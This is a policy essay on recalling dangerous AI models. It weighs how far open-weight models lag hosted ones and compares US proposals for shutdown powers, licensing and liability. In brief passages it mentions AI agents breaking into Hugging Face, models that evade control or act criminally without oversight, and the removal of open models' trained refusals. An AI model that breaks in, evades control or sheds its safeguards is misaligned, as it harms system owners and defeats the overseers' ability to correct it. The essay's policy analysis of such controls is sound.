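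Researchers and commentators still disagree about how much harm open models have done. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Claude Mythos had leaked in April. On this view, a leak would have sped up a rise in cyberattacks without changing their nature. Lambert, who defends open models, largely stood by the claim after a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, but admitted to being nervous about it.

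That month, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This is some reason for concern, because the capability is real and nobody can withdraw it. The finding doesn't show how many people would be harmed, since an attacker would still have to lure them to a malicious website.

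### How far behind the open models are

Open models also reduce the value of recalling a hosted one, because attackers can switch to an open model once it is good enough. The size of this effect depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a broad index of abilities. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the hosted model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, and it grows daily until a stronger open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

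The gap in cybersecurity looks wider. Epoch AI's October estimate is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). AISI's July study found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

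### How much harm a recall can prevent

In this invented example, a hosted model causes $10 million of expected harm a month through cyberattacks, and it would stay online for a year if its developer did not recall it. When an equally capable open model appears, every attacker switches to it at once, so a recall prevents harm only until then. If the recall happens in month R and the open model arrives in month G, the recall prevents $10 million × (G − R) of expected harm, or none if the open model is already out.

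| Invented example: harm prevented by | No equal open model that year | Open model after 3 months | Open model after 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 1 month after release | $110 million | $20 million | $55 million |
| Recall 4 months after release | $80 million | Nothing | $25 million |

The gap starts when the hosted model is released, not when someone discovers the danger, so a late discovery can leave little of it. If the gap is three months and the danger is discovered after one month, a 60-day notice period would last until about the end of the gap, and the recall would prevent almost nothing. A short gap is therefore a reason both to act quickly and to expect less from a recall. If half the attackers would also move to a rival's hosted model during the gap, all the figures in the table would halve.

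Fable 5 gives a rough real-world comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken it on Raschka's index by November 4. If the government had never let Fable 5 return after June 12, the ban would have kept that general level of ability from the public for at most 145 days, and for less time if a rival had offered it sooner.

The table leaves out what defenders do with the extra time. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a similarly capable open model appeared about five months later. Flaws fixed in such a period stay fixed, so a recall can prevent some harm even after attackers have an equivalent model.

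The first developer to publish the weights of a model with a new dangerous capability can no longer recall that model. The release also affects every other developer's decisions, because it makes recalling their own models less useful. A developer that counts only the harm done with its own weights will underestimate the total harm from publishing them.

### What the estimates cannot show

Two models with the same score can have different dangerous abilities. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 at finding known software vulnerabilities but trailed it at writing exploits. An official deciding whether to recall Fable 5 because it can write exploits would learn little from an average score. None of these estimates covers biological weapons, where the gap could be much longer or shorter.

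The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on Epoch's index rest on only a few tests. Raschka points out that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap between released models may understate the labs' lead.

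The estimates also come from a period when nobody had permanently recalled the leading model. Some open models may have caught up partly through distillation, which means training on the answers of hosted models. If so, withdrawing a hosted model early could delay its open equivalent and so prevent more harm than the table suggests.

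## American proposals on who may order a model withdrawn

The United States has no statute designed to take a dangerous AI model off the market, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against Claude Fable 5. By December, members of Congress had proposed several alternatives, and Anthropic had circulated another. Only two of these proposals define an emergency numerically. They use the same figures but differ on whether an official or a judge should decide that an emergency exists.

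### California's "full shutdown"

The first detailed proposal was SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and switching off every copy or modified version the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

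The shutdown requirement didn't cover weights that other people had downloaded. But the bill separately barred developers from making a model available, including by publishing its weights, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

The bill required a shutdown switch and a plan for using it, but gave no official the power to use it. The developer would have decided whether to shut a model down, unless California's attorney general persuaded a court to intervene.

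Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost when a smaller model in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous.

### What the state laws require after release

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. After a model's release, the law mainly requires developers to report incidents. A developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

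New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, generally allows 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They dropped that ban in an agreement with Governor Kathy Hochul that brought the act much closer to SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

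The California and New York laws require slightly more than reporting, because a developer must follow the framework it publishes. But neither law lets an official order a model withdrawn. If a company reported an imminent danger, California could warn hospitals or power companies the next day, but it would need the company's cooperation or a court order to get the model changed.

In November 2026, California published recommendations that include setting its own safety standards and gaining the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. SB 1047 did not offer officials that authority. The governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January.

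### The federal proposals

None of the federal proposals is law.

| Proposal | Who could block a model | What would justify it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | About 45 days for a provisional order; up to 90 for a final one, renewable |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Lack of approval, or danger | Approval needed before release |
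| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Secretary of Commerce | In an emergency, "serious and immediate danger" | Emergency power almost at once; most other rules after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington | An imminent threat to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Depends on the court |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Section 8 would let the secretary suspend or restrict a model, including the developer's internal use of it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. The power to restrict would presumably let the secretary demand a better classifier or a block on one kind of request instead of a shutdown.

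A summary by PolicyRisk gives the time limits in the table. According to the summary, the attorney general could enforce orders in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to handle the cases quickly. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million per violation per day, and willful defiance could carry a prison sentence of up to ten years.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon, acted criminally without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A catastrophic risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending".

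The definition excludes the risk from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere but, unusually, doesn't count other general-purpose AI models as "elsewhere". Anthropic's main argument in June, that rival models could do what Fable 5 had done, would therefore not fit the exclusion. It might fit another phrase, which counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". The definition doesn't explain how the two provisions fit together. Ignoring rivals' models makes sense, because otherwise ten developers with equally dangerous models could each cite the other nine to argue that its own adds no marginal risk.

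The bill also has a slower route. It would require the very largest developers to have government-licensed independent verification organizations judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. American courts make a similar comparison of burden and harm in negligence cases. These organizations must have a procedure for prescribing corrective action, so one of them could presumably tell a developer to restrict a model well before an emergency.

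*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, argues that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. Loss of control over a model would be a reportable incident even if nobody were hurt. OpenAI would therefore have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but the secretary could have issued an emergency order only after finding a risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

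Trahan published a revised version in November without Obernolte's formal backing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision still lets the government block dangerous models, sets no binding federal safety standards, and leaves stronger state laws in place. The details above come from the July text, and the revision may have changed some of them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would create a full licensing system, moving the main decision to before a model's release. Independent organizations would do the verification. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. A licensing system keeps a new model off the market if nobody can tell whether it is safe, whereas an emergency power leaves it on sale. After release, though, the effect of licensing depends on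 how easily the regulator can revoke its approval.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released a discussion draft on December 2. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The sponsors also promise the companies "due process" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Early summaries of SAFE and MONITOR don't specify the standard of proof, the route of appeal or the treatment of open weights.

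Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would decide from the start whether to block a model, and the developer would get a hearing before the order instead of having to appeal afterwards. Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating the bill, after Politico reported on it. The government could stop a model's release or use only if there was an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

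Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the draft autocratic and accused it of letting technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. But Anthropic didn't invent those numbers, which also appear in the July FRONTIER Act and in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Any emergency power needs a threshold, and critics would have a stronger objection to the draft's requirement that the government win in court before it can act.

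In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would make developers build a "kill switch", much as SB 1047 would have. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order the switch's use in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lieu cites the Hugging Face break-in and the "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic as reasons for the bill.

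Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would have created a power to block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws. The duty of care is important because an emergency power to block models binds a developer only once an order arrives. Until then, a developer that discovered a danger on its own could keep quiet and leave the model running, though it might break a reporting rule. A duty of care would apply from the day the developer learned of the danger.

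### Orders and open weights

The July FRONTIER Act addresses open weights before anyone can download them. It lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

Its emergency power also has a gap, because it applies only to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. A cloud business that only runs somebody else's open model would seem to fall outside the definition, although it could switch off its own copy. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, the secretary could order its developer to stop supplying it, but would apparently need some other law to make the cloud business stop running it.

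### A liability bill that resets the clock

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 model bill for state legislatures, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would work through lawsuits. It defines a frontier model as a product even if the developer supplies it as a service, which would settle a question American courts are still arguing about. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider how well the developer monitored it after release and whether the developer had processes for "timely investigation, mitigation, model update, or withdrawal". Following government regulations would not be a complete defense, so a developer licensed under the MONITOR Act could still lose a lawsuit.

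The bill also makes it harder to escape liability by publishing weights. A developer normally stops counting as the manufacturer if an outsider substantially alters the model and the alteration causes the harm. But this exception doesn't cover changes that the developer knew, or should have known, the release would make possible. Those changes would presumably include removing an open model's trained refusals. Businesses that host or resell a defective model could share the liability if their conduct helped cause the harm.

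The date in this exception affects the incentive to patch. A developer can use the exception only if the alteration was not reasonably foreseeable "at the time of release or last update". Suppose a developer releases a model in January and lets customers train it further on their own data. In March, a researcher publishes a training technique that nobody could have predicted, and it gives the model expert-level ability to attack water systems. In June, a criminal uses the technique and hurts people.

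If the developer has not updated the model since January, it can argue that the alteration was unforeseeable in January. If it issued an update in April, even one that fixed something unrelated, the court would ask what was foreseeable in April, when the technique was already public, and the developer would have lost its defense by updating. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise it to delay all updates, or to address the March technique in any April update. The bill's drafters presumably want the second response, but the wording also gives developers a reason to delay.

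Other parts of the bill reduce this problem. The court would examine the developer's monitoring and its processes for updating or withdrawing the model, and ignoring the March report would count against it. The developer might also still be liable as part of the model's "value chain". Developers of popular hosted models update them so often that the relevant date would rarely be far in the past. The problem is worse for a model that its developer has largely stopped maintaining, which may be most in need of a patch. The bill doesn't define "update", so it is unclear whether a new classifier would reset the date.

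An American bill would remove the perverse incentive if it referred, as the European Union's liability directive does, to the last time the developer was able to update the model, instead of the last time it actually did so.

### Agency, court or emergency order

People who want an agency in charge mostly argue that someone has to act before harm occurs. In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media urged Congress to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding standards and to make independent audits compulsory. In its letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that companies have not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of models. An agency can also compare products and follow up on a remedy, as the federal regulator did with Tesla's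 Autopilot update. American courts often defer to agencies on recalls for similar reasons.

An agency also has to be competent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another commentary on the July bill, criticizes how little the bill does to set up that office. An official ruling on a disputed jailbreak needs people who can reproduce it, and an understaffed office would probably rely on the developer's own tests.

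Lawsuits have different strengths from regulation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that courts can adapt to new technology case by case, without waiting for a regulator to rewrite its rules. Companies may also find it harder to capture many courts in different states than one central agency. And tort law already applies, while regulation may take years.

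But the same article describes tort law as a supplement, and its authors would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Victims may never learn that an AI model contributed to their harm. Cases can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most settle before then. Damages beyond what a company can pay also add no deterrence. For example, a hypothetical company worth $50 billion has the same financial reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster as a $500 billion one. This is a serious weakness because the strongest arguments for withdrawing a model concern very large disasters.

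The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act and the kill-switch bill want an official who can act within hours. Critics usually object that such a power is easy to abuse. Rozenshtein cited the Fable 5 order as an example, calling it a "standardless export letter" based on contested facts and personality conflicts. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber skills, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. This doesn't prove that the officials had a political motive, but if the law had required a written finding, they would have had to explain why they were acting against Fable 5 and not GPT-5.5.

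A written finding helps only if the law also defines what officials must find. Bureau of AI notes that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" is a measurement, and that public summaries don't specify what evidence would be enough. It also warns that a shutdown power is of little use if nobody has tested the procedure or identified what else would stop working.

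Anthropic's draft offers the most protection against arbitrary orders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" before the June order. A judge might be too slow, depending on the procedure. Courts can issue temporary orders very quickly, as in the case of the alleged stalker's ChatGPT account, but a dispute about what a model can do would probably take longer.

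The word "imminent" may limit the government more than the judge does. In the earlier invented example, a model has a 1 in 500 chance of enabling a $5 billion cyberattack over six months. That damage is five times the $1 billion threshold, but a judge might well refuse to call a 0.2% chance an imminent threat. A commerce secretary who read the July FRONTIER Act carefully might reach the same conclusion. Emergency powers suit a danger that is about to occur, but developers will more often discover a capability that someone might misuse at some unknown time. In those cases, a standing regulator or a general duty of care would be more useful than either kind of emergency order.

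In a real emergency, an official could act first and a judge could review the decision soon afterwards. The July FRONTIER Act moves toward this approach, but its provisional orders would last too long. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, so a similar dispute could begin and end within a single 45-day order, again without a ruling on whether the shutdown was lawful. Requiring a judge to confirm the order within about a week would let officials act just as fast on the first day, but would make them produce their evidence while a ruling could still affect the shutdown.
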